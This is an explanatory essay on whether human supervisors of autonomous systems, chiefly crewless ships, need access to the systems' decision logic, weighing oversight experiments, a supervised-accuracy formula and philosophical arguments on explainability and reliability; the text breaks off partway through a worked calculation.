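# Explaining autonomous decisions to human supervisors: a technical requirement or a matter for regulation?

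## What supervisors of autonomous systems do and what they can be shown

An autonomous system makes decisions without waiting for a person. It may steer a ship, run a chemical plant, or decide which benefit claims to pay. A provider builds and supplies the system, and the organisation that uses it, the deployer, usually assigns someone to watch it and to stop, correct or overrule it. That person is the supervisor, or the operator if the system is a vehicle, ship or plant. People disagree about how much the supervisor has to see. Some think nobody can supervise a decision without access to what produced it, so engineers have to build explanation into the system. Others think tested reliability is enough for the supervisor, and that providers and deployers owe transparency to regulators, courts and the people the decisions affect.

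On a cargo ship with nobody on the bridge, software may choose the collision-avoidance manoeuvres while a person ashore supervises. Suppose another ship approaches head-on. The international collision regulations require both ships to turn to starboard (right), but the supervisor sees the cargo ship turn to port. The supervisor cannot tell from the heading alone whether the software has detected a fishing boat to starboard that is hard to make out on the chart, or has misread a radar echo and is steering towards the same side as the other ship.

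Autonomous ships are still few, but the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for them in May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) calls the place ashore where supervisors work a Remote Operations Centre, and lists human oversight and control among its objectives. The code is voluntary for now. Under it, the master remains responsible for the ship even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Working from the draft text, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees an apparent contradiction in the code, which defines autonomous functions as those that run without human intervention but then requires human oversight of them. Much of that tension goes away if deciding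 and supervising are separate jobs, because software can choose a manoeuvre unaided while a person keeps the power to override it.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

How much use the supervisor could make of an explanation depends on what the job is, and "supervision" covers at least three.

Some supervisors must approve each decision before the software can steer the ship. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a test display in which the software detects an encounter and proposes a track, and the supervisor either approves it or takes over the vessel. The software simulates the encounter ahead of time, so the proposal arrives before the ship has to turn. At sea that can leave minutes to decide, since Rule 8 of the collision regulations, which *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) reprints, requires action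 to be "made in ample time". But the planner in the study recomputes its choice every five seconds, which is too often for a person to approve each one, so the supervisor approves the manoeuvre as it looked when the software proposed it.

A supervisor who watches and intervenes has less time, because the ship acts unless someone stops it. In the example, it is already turning when the person ashore notices. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) gave 32 gamers and navigators either 20 or 60 seconds to intervene on a simulator. Participants did worse with the shorter window, with three vessels rather than one, and without a decision support system.

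People may need longer than either window. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge, a fair stand-in for an alarm from an autonomous ship. In the calls they remembered as most stressful, the masters took an average of about 3.1 minutes to arrive and grasp the situation, out of about 8.1 minutes available. These times are recollections, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console does not have to make. The masters also rated the handover by a colleague as effective in 27 of 37 such cases but the bridge alarms as effective in only 18, and an operator ashore may have only the alarms. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundation models on the bridge* that most remote centres now have one operator per vessel, but the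 industry expects one person or a small team to cover many. An operator will then spend part of the window working out what is happening on a ship they were not watching.

Reviewers work after the manoeuvre and may have hours or months to examine it. They cannot undo that port turn, but they can discover that the software tends to turn to port when rain clutters the radar, and then the provider can retrain it or the deployer can keep it out of such weather. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this work as a separate layer, called systemic oversight, distinct from real-time oversight, which catches single outputs before they do harm. One person can do both. For example, a radiologist may correct a machine's finding for one patient and also report a run of similar errors. Reviewers depend on logging, the automatic recording of inputs, outputs and events, because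 nobody can reliably reconstruct what the system did not record.

### What the display could contain

For the port turn, a display could offer any of the following, roughly in order of how much there is to take in:

1. The action: the ship is turning 12 degrees to port, perhaps with its planned track drawn on the chart.
2. A confidence figure, such as 0.8 that the echo to starboard is a vessel.
3. The inputs, meaning the radar, camera and position data that the software used.
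4. The reasons: a starboard turn would have passed too close to a fishing boat.
5. The predicted outcome, for instance that the two ships will pass 900 metres apart in eleven minutes.
6. The full computation, every number between the sensor data and the rudder order.

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues warn that showing supervisors everything at once would probably overload them. Their radar screens for supervising automated collision avoidance present the information in layers. The first layer shows the decision, with the planned track for the next three six-minute steps and the letters "GW" for "give way". The second adds the analysis, with the ship on a collision course in red and a marker for where the supervisor's own ship has room to manoeuvre. Only the last layer shows all the inputs, including the status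 of the sensors.

A confidence figure is easy to misread, though it looks like the simplest addition. The US National Academies' committee report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty: in the sensor data, in how the system classifies a situation, in its forecast, and in whether the chosen action will work. An unlabelled 0.8 beside the port turn could refer to any of them.

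The same committee's main distinction is between display transparency and explanation. Display transparency is live information about what the system is doing and will do next, and experimenters usually add it in levels. Explanation gives the logic behind an action afterwards. The committee expects people under time pressure to decide mainly from the live display, and expects explanations mostly to improve their understanding for the next occasion. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the takeover times above. The officer who has to approve a track in advance has more time to consider reasons than the operator who has 20 seconds to stop a turn.

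An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why the system made a decision. The decision logic is the inputs, rules or learned computation that actually produced the decision. An explanation can be plausible but wrong about the decision logic, for example if it mentions a fishing boat that the software never detected. It takes separate tests to establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision.

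Jose and colleagues' display shows how software can derive a reason from the decision logic itself. Their planner scores a set of course and speed changes on seven costs, including collision risk, compliance with the collision regulations, and departure from the planned course, and picks the one with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the program compares it with an alternative, such as a port turn. It finds the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre beats the alternative by the widest margin and gives the matching quantity, such as the passing distance, in a short sentence.

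Four experienced deck officers tried software that proposes manoeuvres and explains them, using recorded encounters. In the first, simple encounter, one officer paid little attention to the explanations because the drawn track was enough. In a harder one, with two ships approaching head-on, three officers declined the software's proposal. They wanted to talk to the other ships and then make a manoeuvre that breaks one of the collision rules. Better access to the decision logic would not have changed much, because the reasons on the screen already came from the planner's cost function and the planner did not have the option the officers wanted.

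### Why the full computation of a neural network says so little

For that planner, a patient engineer could read even the last item on the list, because it consists of seven named costs for each candidate and their sum. A neural network can't be read this way, although anyone who has the file can inspect all of it. A network that chose the port turn would have taken in the sensor readings as a long row of numbers and multiplied them by weights, which are numbers fixed during training. It would have added up the products, passed each sum through a simple function, and repeated this layer after layer until it had one score per manoeuvre. A computer can save every intermediate value, so an engineer can replay the decision, or delete one radar echo and see whether the turn changes.

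But the values carry no labels. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are good, and nothing makes a particular number stand for "fishing boat" or "give way". A concept the network uses may be spread over thousands of values, each of which also plays a part in other concepts. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guide to assuring the safety of such systems, Ward asks whether a model's parameters "even map to human-understandable concepts". The National Academies' committee thought it might not be possible to explain deep-learning systems at the causal level. Researchers can recover parts of such an explanation with time and special tools. The operator has neither, and someone who can already see the ship turning learns nothing more from a file of several million numbers.

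Some networks can also produce written rationales for their choices. The emergency system of Christensen and colleagues uses a model that takes in camera images and text, picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set of safe candidates, and gives a brief rationale. The rationale is far easier to read than the network's weights, but it is another output of the same network, and a supervisor cannot tell from the wording whether it matches the computation behind the choice.

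### Who needs the reasons, and when

Someone who demands an explanation of the port turn may want either of two things, and people in the dispute tend to treat them as one.

One purpose of explanations is to help the supervisor. Experiments can test whether a person who sees the reasons for a turn stops more bad turns, or lets more good ones go ahead, than a person who sees only the track. Based on their reading of the research, Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations and transparency do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

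The other is an explanation for people other than the supervisor, none of whom needs it while the ship is turning. A regulator wants it before the ship sails, to judge whether the software is fit for the route. An investigator or a court wants it after an accident, and an affected person may want it too, whether the system made a decision about them or they bear the consequences. Ward sorts these needs by scope as well as by time. Developers mostly have to understand the model as a whole, while accident investigators have to know why it made one particular decision.

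*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) works through an imagined accident at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is going to hit another vessel, but the link to the ship fails before the operator sends a command. The ship has its own collision-avoidance system, but the software that combines the sensor data does not classify the obstacle in time. The ship holds its course, and the collision is fatal. An on-screen explanation would have been useless to the operator, who already knew what was wrong but could not intervene. An investigator, however, would need to know what data the sensors delivered, how the software interpreted it, and when the link failed.

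The crew of the other vessel are affected persons too, and before the collision they need to be able to see what the autonomous vessel is doing. Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should, if circumstances allow, be large enough to be "readily apparent to another vessel". Mariners on different ships have long coordinated by making their actions easy to see, mostly without knowing each other's reasons.

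An experiment in which explanations fail to help operators does not settle whether a court should have them. Good reasons for giving an investigator the decision logic are also not evidence that the operator can use it.

### Measuring whether supervision helps

The question about the supervisor has a numerical form. Let *a* be the share of the system's decisions that are right. The hit rate *h* is the share of those right decisions that the supervisor lets stand, and the correct rejection rate *r* is the share of wrong decisions that the supervisor overrules. Assume that overruling a wrong decision yields a right one, and that overruling a right decision yields a wrong one. Then

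supervised accuracy = *a*·*h* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

Without a supervisor, the accuracy is *a*. Supervision therefore helps only if the supervisor catches more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − *a*)·*r* is greater than *a*·(1 − *h*).

Suppose the ship's software makes 1,000 manoeuvres and gets 950 right, so *a* = 0.95. The supervisor lets 98% of the right ones stand (*h* = 0.98) and so overrules 19 good manoeuvres. If the supervisor also catches 30% of the 50 bad ones (*r* = 0.30), that saves 15. The result is 946 right manoeuvres, or 0.946, which is worse than leaving the software alone. To break even, the supervisor has to catch 19 of the 50, a correct rejection rate of 0.38.

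The better the system, the harder this gets. With the hit rate held at 0.98, the break-even point moves as follows:

| Share of decisions that are right (*a*) | Correct rejection rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | impossible, even if the supervisor catches every error |

The supervisor's effect on accuracy depends on how well they tell right decisions from wrong ones. At *a* = 0.95 there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so the supervisor improves accuracy only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. Overruling at random lowers accuracy. Accepting everything gives a hit rate *h* of 1 and a correct rejection rate *r* of 0, and leaves accuracy unchanged. This is the extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough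 checking. An explanation that only makes supervisors more trusting moves them towards this extreme by raising *h* and lowering *r*.

A single figure for "performance with explanations" can therefore mislead, and the better experiments report separately how often people correctly use the system's advice and how often they correctly reject it. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, cited by the National Academies' committee, adding uncertainty information to a display raised correct use by 2% and correct rejection by 14%.

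The formula leaves out how serious each error is and whether overrides come in time, which both matter a lot for ships. It counts a needless detour and a collision as one error each. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override, the supervisor in the worked example breaks even at *r* = 0.038 instead of 0.38, and supervision is easily worth having. If errors count equally but only half of the overrides come in time to put things right, the supervisor has to spot 76% of the bad manoeuvres to break even.

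Somebody also has to judge which decisions were right. A panel of captains might decide that the three officers were right to reject the software's proposal so that they could talk to the other ships and break a rule, but a panel that went strictly by the collision regulations might disagree.

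## Arguments for and against requiring access to the decision logic

Philosophers have debated access to the decision logic mostly in the context of medicine. A doctor gets a diagnosis or a recommended dose from an opaque system, one whose path from input to output nobody can follow, and has to decide what to do with it. Those who think reliability is enough point out that doctors are used to making such decisions.

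### The case that reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should not hold machines to a standard it does not meet itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. In his view, accuracy should come before explainability where nobody understands the underlying causes well, because doctors have a duty to prevent harm, and a less accurate system leaves more diseases undiagnosed and sends more people for needless tests. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out this reasoning but rejects the conclusion.

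A convincing explanation can also do damage. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as they could because of a plausible theory that this made cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that it was false.

London's opponents also have a good example, a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It did so because hospitals were sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question its data could answer, and that deployers should use a system only for the exact task it was tested on. This is hard for deployers to follow, because a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have to realise, without looking inside it, that nobody had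 tested it for that.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a theory of knowledge for this position, called computational reliabilism. On their view, a doctor has good grounds to believe an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor cannot follow the calculation, but can trust the dose if dose-AI is reliable. Four indicators, which they take over from work on computer simulations, count towards reliability:

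- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- A track record of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the field.

Expert knowledge can disqualify a system that passes the other tests. In Buijsman's example, software that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on an accuracy test, but experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. Durán's later *Beyond transparency* (2025) widens the list to any method, metric, practice or domain knowledge that confers reliability. Widening the list makes it harder to say when a system has failed to qualify.

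Durán and Jongsma also doubt that looking inside an opaque system would help. To make such a system transparent, engineers typically write a second program that shows what mattered in the first, perhaps as a heat map. The doctor cannot follow the second program either, so must take the heat map on trust. This is a serious problem for explanations that engineers add from outside, but less so for the collision-avoidance planner of Jose and colleagues, whose explanations come from the same seven costs it uses to choose a manoeuvre.

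They want people to stay in the loop rather than have doctors simply obey the algorithm, because a trustworthy output does not settle what to do. They also count transparency as a further indicator of reliability. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both trust the prediction and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) begin their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, with this difference between having good grounds to believe an output and having good grounds to act on it, and they still see reasons for fear.

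In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a "black box problem". She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that it is more useful to discuss why people want interpretability. If they want justification, she gives the reliabilist answer that an algorithm's reliability can justify trusting its outputs. If they want to prevent discrimination, auditors can compare outcomes between groups, such as the share of claims a benefit system refuses for men and for women, and engineers can correct a bias without knowing how the system reaches its scores. The hardest purpose is reconciliation, or deciding what to do when a person disagrees with a machine's output. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the machine used. A doctor who knows that a patient fell last week, and that the machine had no record of the fall, has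 a good reason to prefer their own diagnosis.

Supervisors constantly have to deal with disagreement, and a reliability figure is not much help with it. If the operator knows only that the ship's software chooses well 95% of the time, that figure applies equally to the port turn and every other turn, so it is no reason to stop one rather than another. Knowing where the figure applies, for instance in clear weather but not in rain, helps more. Information that differs between good turns and bad ones would help most, and it might come from the software's reasons or from another source, such as a camera.

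### Buijsman's reply on the critics' own terms

Buijsman grants for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but denies that the system's accuracy determines them, because in high-stakes work a person usually stands between the system and the outcome. In the supervised-accuracy formula, London's argument is about *a*, but patients' outcomes depend on *a*, *h* and *r* together. Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored a system that was more accurate than they were, and others in which they put in less effort as the system got better.

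Explanations would not necessarily fix this. He admits that most experiments with the usual kinds of explanation found little or no improvement, but he blames the explanations used. People who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case, and on most philosophical accounts someone who has grasped an explanation should be. So he thinks these experiments reveal little about the effect of real understanding. One could excuse any number of failed experiments this way, but researchers could test his claim by finding explanations that make people better at predicting the system and then checking whether their decisions improve too. He points to a few studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easier to check did reduce over-reliance.

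He also doubts that people would do the hard work of giving and following reasons in high-stakes decisions if it did not improve those decisions. This is weaker evidence, since people also give reasons to persuade others or to avoid blame.

The rest of his argument concerns what happens after a mistake. A claimant may accept every fact in the file and still think the reasoning was wrong, but nobody can rebut reasoning they have not seen. Developers can also repair a fault more precisely if they know its cause. He concedes that they can sometimes work out the cause from the errors alone. For example, it is easy to guess why Tesla's self-driving software once took a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. He expects most errors to be subtler. He also concedes that a diagnosis may not lead to a targeted repair, because engineers can do little to a neural network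 except retrain it on different data. This part of the argument is about claimants, reviewers and developers, not the supervisor.

Reliabilists can accept the point about people and systems working together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats the joint performance of person and machine as one more indicator of reliability. A hospital that followed this approach would test doctor and system as a team. Buijsman could hardly object, because he concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. But he doubts that opaque systems will often lead to better results when a person's job is to accept or reject their output. Grote also focuses on performance in *The Allure of Simplicity*, which discusses medicine. He considers opacity a problem insofar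 as it threatens how well a system works on new cases or how well clinician and machine decide together.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman does not want deployers to give up opaque systems. He asks that someone be able to explain the final decision, and he would organise the work so that the explanation need not mention the machine. He gives three examples:

- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would narrow them down. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results.
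- In a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined each patient's images independently, and a warning from either sent the patient for further tests.
- A health insurer's software pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee judges the rest without help from the software, and can explain any refusal.

He would avoid systems whose output is practically the final decision, with a person there to check it. The autonomous ship is such a system. Its software makes the turn, and an operator with 20 seconds to intervene cannot order a test.

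Part of the proposal works at this speed. An operator who sees on their own radar that the port turn leads towards the other ship can stop the turn and later explain why. Explaining a turn they allowed is harder, because "nothing looked wrong" may be an honest answer but does not explain why the ship turned.

The insurer's scheme looks like a better model, because Buijsman accepts that reliability alone justifies its automated payments. A ship's software could similarly make the easy turns and leave the hard ones to the operator. However, the operator may have little time to understand a difficult encounter at sea, whereas a difficult insurance claim can wait a few days. The insurer's software also makes only decisions that favour the claimant, while a ship's software can kill someone by turning badly or failing to turn.

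The deployer might instead have the operator set limits hours before any encounter, such as the minimum passing distance, the top speed in fog and the waters where the software may act alone. The operator can give reasons for each. The software could also slow the ship when its confidence is low, to give the operator more time, although an aircraft can slow down much less. Within those limits, tested reliability would still be the only justification for a particular turn, which is roughly what Durán and Jongsma offer. Given his concession, Buijsman would need an argument that does not depend on outcomes if he wanted to forbid such a ship even when it was safer than a crewed one.

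*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a compelling case against opaque autonomous systems but not against every medical system that lacks explainability. This poses a problem for ships, because the systems that act by themselves also leave a supervisor the least time to read an explanation.

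### What affected persons can demand

Some arguments for explanation don't depend on outcomes. Philosophers call these arguments procedural because they hold that the way a decision was made can wrong someone even if the decision was correct.

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to help improve its schools by scoring teachers and informing decisions about whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who never learns what he is supposed to have done. She argues that such people lack "informed self-advocacy", which consists of representation (putting one's interests to the people who make the rules), agency (planning one's conduct to fit the rules) and accountability (getting mistakes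 and unfairness put right). A teacher who doesn't know how the score works would struggle to do any of these.

Vredenburgh concludes that individuals have a right to an explanation from decision-makers in hierarchical institutions they cannot realistically avoid. The explanation should cover the rules, what justifies them and how they led to the result. Institutions can violate this right even when clerks make the decisions without a computer.

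Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is more concerned with power. Governments and platforms use computational systems to govern people, and he thinks they need those people's authorisation, which people cannot meaningfully give or withdraw if they cannot tell how the power is being used. He imagines a town whose computer secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record. If a constable orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot tell whether the order carries any authority.

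Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the person affected. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules and data the system used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised it. He says explicitly that this does not require a detailed technical account of how a complex model works.

He also replies to London that patients can reasonably accept a treatment that nobody understands because trials have tested it, they have reason to trust their doctor, and the doctor's interests align with theirs. These conditions often don't hold when institutions use algorithms to exercise power. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a system predicts that he would be rearrested, nobody can check the prediction, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

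Neither Vredenburgh's argument nor Lazar's depends on what a supervisor needs. Washington could have satisfied Vredenburgh with an office that answered teachers' letters within a month, even if the official monitoring the scores saw no reasons for them. Showing the reasons only to that official would not have weakened the teachers' complaint. Similarly, Lazar thinks an army should explain its AI-assisted decisions to elected representatives in a secure setting, which leaves open what the officer supervising the system should be shown.

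Sometimes, though, the supervisor must also explain the decision to the person it affects, as when a benefits officer signs the letter refusing a claim. That officer needs reasons to pass on, whether or not they also help to catch errors.

The procedural arguments also apply much better to benefit offices than to ships. The crew of a fishing boat do not belong to an institution run by a cargo ship's software, and the software does not govern them when it changes the ship's course. They can, however, demand safe navigation and, if there is a collision, a proper investigation.

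*No right to an explanation* argues that affected people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Buijsman thinks that deployers can meet part of the demand by publishing a system's goals, performance and biases, so that people can object to the system as a whole. But that would not have helped a teacher who thought the system was generally sound but her own score was wrong.

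### How much a supervisor needs to know

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, address the supervisor's needs directly. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: the supervisor can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
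- Epistemic access: they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- Self-control: they can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders fails this condition.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises university admissions and overrules the system when it ranks people of colour highly may meet the other three conditions but not this one.

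Epistemic access covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how the supervisor can intervene and what would happen if they did. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, and they mention explainability only as one measure that could arguably help. In one of their examples, a supervisor realises that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as effective oversight, and the supervisor need not know why the robot moved.

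How much of the decision logic a supervisor needs depends on what else they can find out. The robot's supervisor can see the danger. In the case of the port turn, the operator needs to know whether there is a fishing boat to starboard. The software's explanation would include one if the software had detected it, but a camera could show whether it was really there. An official supervising a system that detects benefit fraud has no comparably quick way to check. When the system flags a claimant, the official can either investigate the case from scratch or ask what the flag is based on. If there are hundreds of flags a week, they may only have time to check the decision logic.

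Access to the decision logic can be useful when supervisors are able to check decisions independently but have little time. In the workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. They had a sample solution, so they could have judged any single answer themselves. Many tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use their understanding of the system's strengths and weaknesses to find points it should not have awarded, and asked for more insight into its capabilities and how it decided. The researchers did not measure whether this insight would have helped participants catch more errors. A provider could also supply some of this knowledge before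 the work begins. Sterz and colleagues recommend training in which supervisors practise on the system's errors.

Knowledge is of limited use to a supervisor who has no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of drone supervision, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. How knowledgeable they felt may not reflect how much they knew. Still, a deployer who wants a better-informed supervisor should probably first check that the supervisor can do something worthwhile with the information.

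Supervisors may also have a claim to access for their own protection. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who lacks epistemic access is not morally responsible for the outcome, so a deployer that intends to blame the operator for a bad decision by the system has to give the operator enough information to recognise one. Durán and Jongsma would say that this need not include the inner workings, since doctors already answer for mistakes with MRI scanners that they don't fully understand. That seems right for doctors who know when a scan is likely to mislead them, but not for a supervisor who has never learned when the software fails.

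### The comparison with human subordinates

Commanders have always supervised people whose reasoning they cannot inspect, which makes it look unfair to demand more of a machine. Kovite (2019), a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, collects evidence in *I, Black Box* that people cannot reliably inspect their own reasoning either. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that they liked the box, or that their mother used it, and none mentioned the word pair. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the other one. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

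Kovite does not conclude that machines can do without explanations. She thinks software that can explain itself could be more transparent than a soldier and easier to correct. This depends on the explanations being faithful. A system that produced plausible reasons after the fact would have the same fault she finds in people.

Lazar has a good answer to the charge of a double standard. Institutions need to know what evidence an official used, what procedure they followed and whether they had the authority to decide, but rarely need to know what the official was thinking. Officials can answer such questions without analysing their private motives, and providers could build systems that record the same information.

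Buijsman adds that other people can judge a reason even if it is an imperfect account of the decision. If a junior officer says they turned to port because of a fishing boat, and the master can see the boat, the master has good grounds to accept the turn, whatever really prompted it. But if the boat was only an excuse, the master has learned little about what the officer will do next time. To predict that, the master needs a faithful explanation or long experience with the officer.

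The comparison with machines is weakest on experience. A master has usually been a junior officer and knows the mistakes that tired junior officers make, but supervising human drivers would not have prepared anyone for an automated one that brakes for the moon. A master can also question an officer before the ship turns, though the answer may not be useful. Before American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing about 40 civilians, an aircrew member asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. According to Kovite, the person on the ground replied that the people there were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound.

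The comparison is therefore an argument against requiring complete access to a machine's decision logic, because supervisors oversee people without that kind of access. However, they have a good idea of how people go wrong, and supervisors of machines have to learn the same about machines.

### How a panel of experts divided

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 experts whether they agreed that "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." About 23 of them (77%) disagreed or strongly disagreed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*.

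Many said that oversight and explainability do different jobs, so having one does not remove the need for the other. Some focused on the supervisor's need for explanations. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that people who cannot see how a system reaches its conclusions end up rubber-stamping them, and Linda Leopold of H&M Group argued that effective oversight relies on explainability. Others considered who else needs explanations. Renato Leite Monteiro of the telecoms company e& wanted individuals to be able to challenge decisions about them, and Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW mentioned developers who debug systems and regulators who check compliance.

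The doubters mostly questioned whether explanation is feasible. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that the systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki thought modern systems are often too complex for a clear description of their behaviour. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute saw both sides. She said that supervisors who don't understand how a system decides will find it harder to adjust. But she also said that explanation is sometimes impossible, and that strong oversight and domain expertise then have to suffice.

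A panel like this can show which arguments persuade people in the field. But the organisers chose the members, many of whom work for companies that use AI, and asked for their opinions, so the 77% is not evidence of how well anyone supervises with or without explanations. Nor is it a clear vote for giving supervisors access. Someone who thinks that explanations are useless to supervisors but that claimants have a right to them should also reject the statement, because good supervision does not give claimants an explanation. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered wanted people to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose. The panel might have divided quite differently if the organisers had asked separately about supervisors, regulators and affected persons.

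## Experiments with operators who supervise vehicles, ships and plants

Experimenters test whether supervisors do better when they see a system's reasons. They set up a simulated control station, show more of the reasoning on some missions than on others, and often compare hit rates and correct rejection rates. The experiments vary operator transparency, the live information that the National Academies' committee called display transparency.

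### The three-level model

Many of these experiments follow a model that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It has three levels, and each display normally includes the levels below it:

1. Goals: what the system is trying to do and what it plans to do next.
2. Reasoning: why it prefers this plan, including the constraints it took into account.
3. Predicted outcomes: what will happen if the plan goes ahead, often with a sign of how uncertain this is.

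For the ship in the earlier example, level 1 would be the planned turn to port, level 2 the fishing boat to starboard, and level 3 the forecast that the ships will pass 900 metres apart. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the model. Two of the 17 used the same simulator, which showed most of this information with icons. A numbered icon on the map marked the machine's next waypoint, a clock meant its priority was saving time, and a red box beside the clock meant it expected to lose time. A light red border around an icon meant the information was uncertain.

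Researchers define the transparency levels differently. Some count the result of a calculation as level 2 and the steps that led to it as level 3, while others put the steps in level 2. A "high transparency" display in one experiment can therefore show less than a "medium" one in another, so it is safer to compare what was on the screens than to compare the labels.

### Choosing a vehicle with a fallible recommender

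In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates each ran 200 missions. In every mission, the student sent one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area. The better vehicle had the best combined score for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and the weights of these three measures changed from mission to mission. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, the student could consider just one measure, but with 45%, 45% and 10% they had to balance two. Symbols on the map marked conditions such as rain, which changed a vehicle's scores only if they lay on its path.

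A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. Students knew it was imperfect, and after each mission they learned whether its recommendation and their own choice had been right.

For half of the missions, the display was sparse (roughly level 1) and showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each score. For the other half, a fuller display covering all three levels also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, with bar graphs of the calculation. The symbol of any condition the Recommender had counted appeared above each bar, with the amount added or subtracted for it. When the Recommender was wrong, it had either left out a condition or used the wrong amount for its effect. The fuller display showed these mistakes as a missing symbol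 or a number that differed from the one on the map. With the sparse display, a student could find the mistake only by working out the mission independently.

The means below average the students who also saw a confidence rating, discussed later, with those who did not. (One table in the paper has the two hit rates swapped, but the other tables and the statistical tests agree on the order given here.)

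| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (*h*) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate (*r*) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The effect on the hit rate was large. Its partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the display accounts for once other influences are set aside, was 0.34, and researchers already call 0.14 large. The correct rejection rate did not change significantly. Putting Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's rates into the formula for supervised accuracy gives:

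sparse display: 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.825
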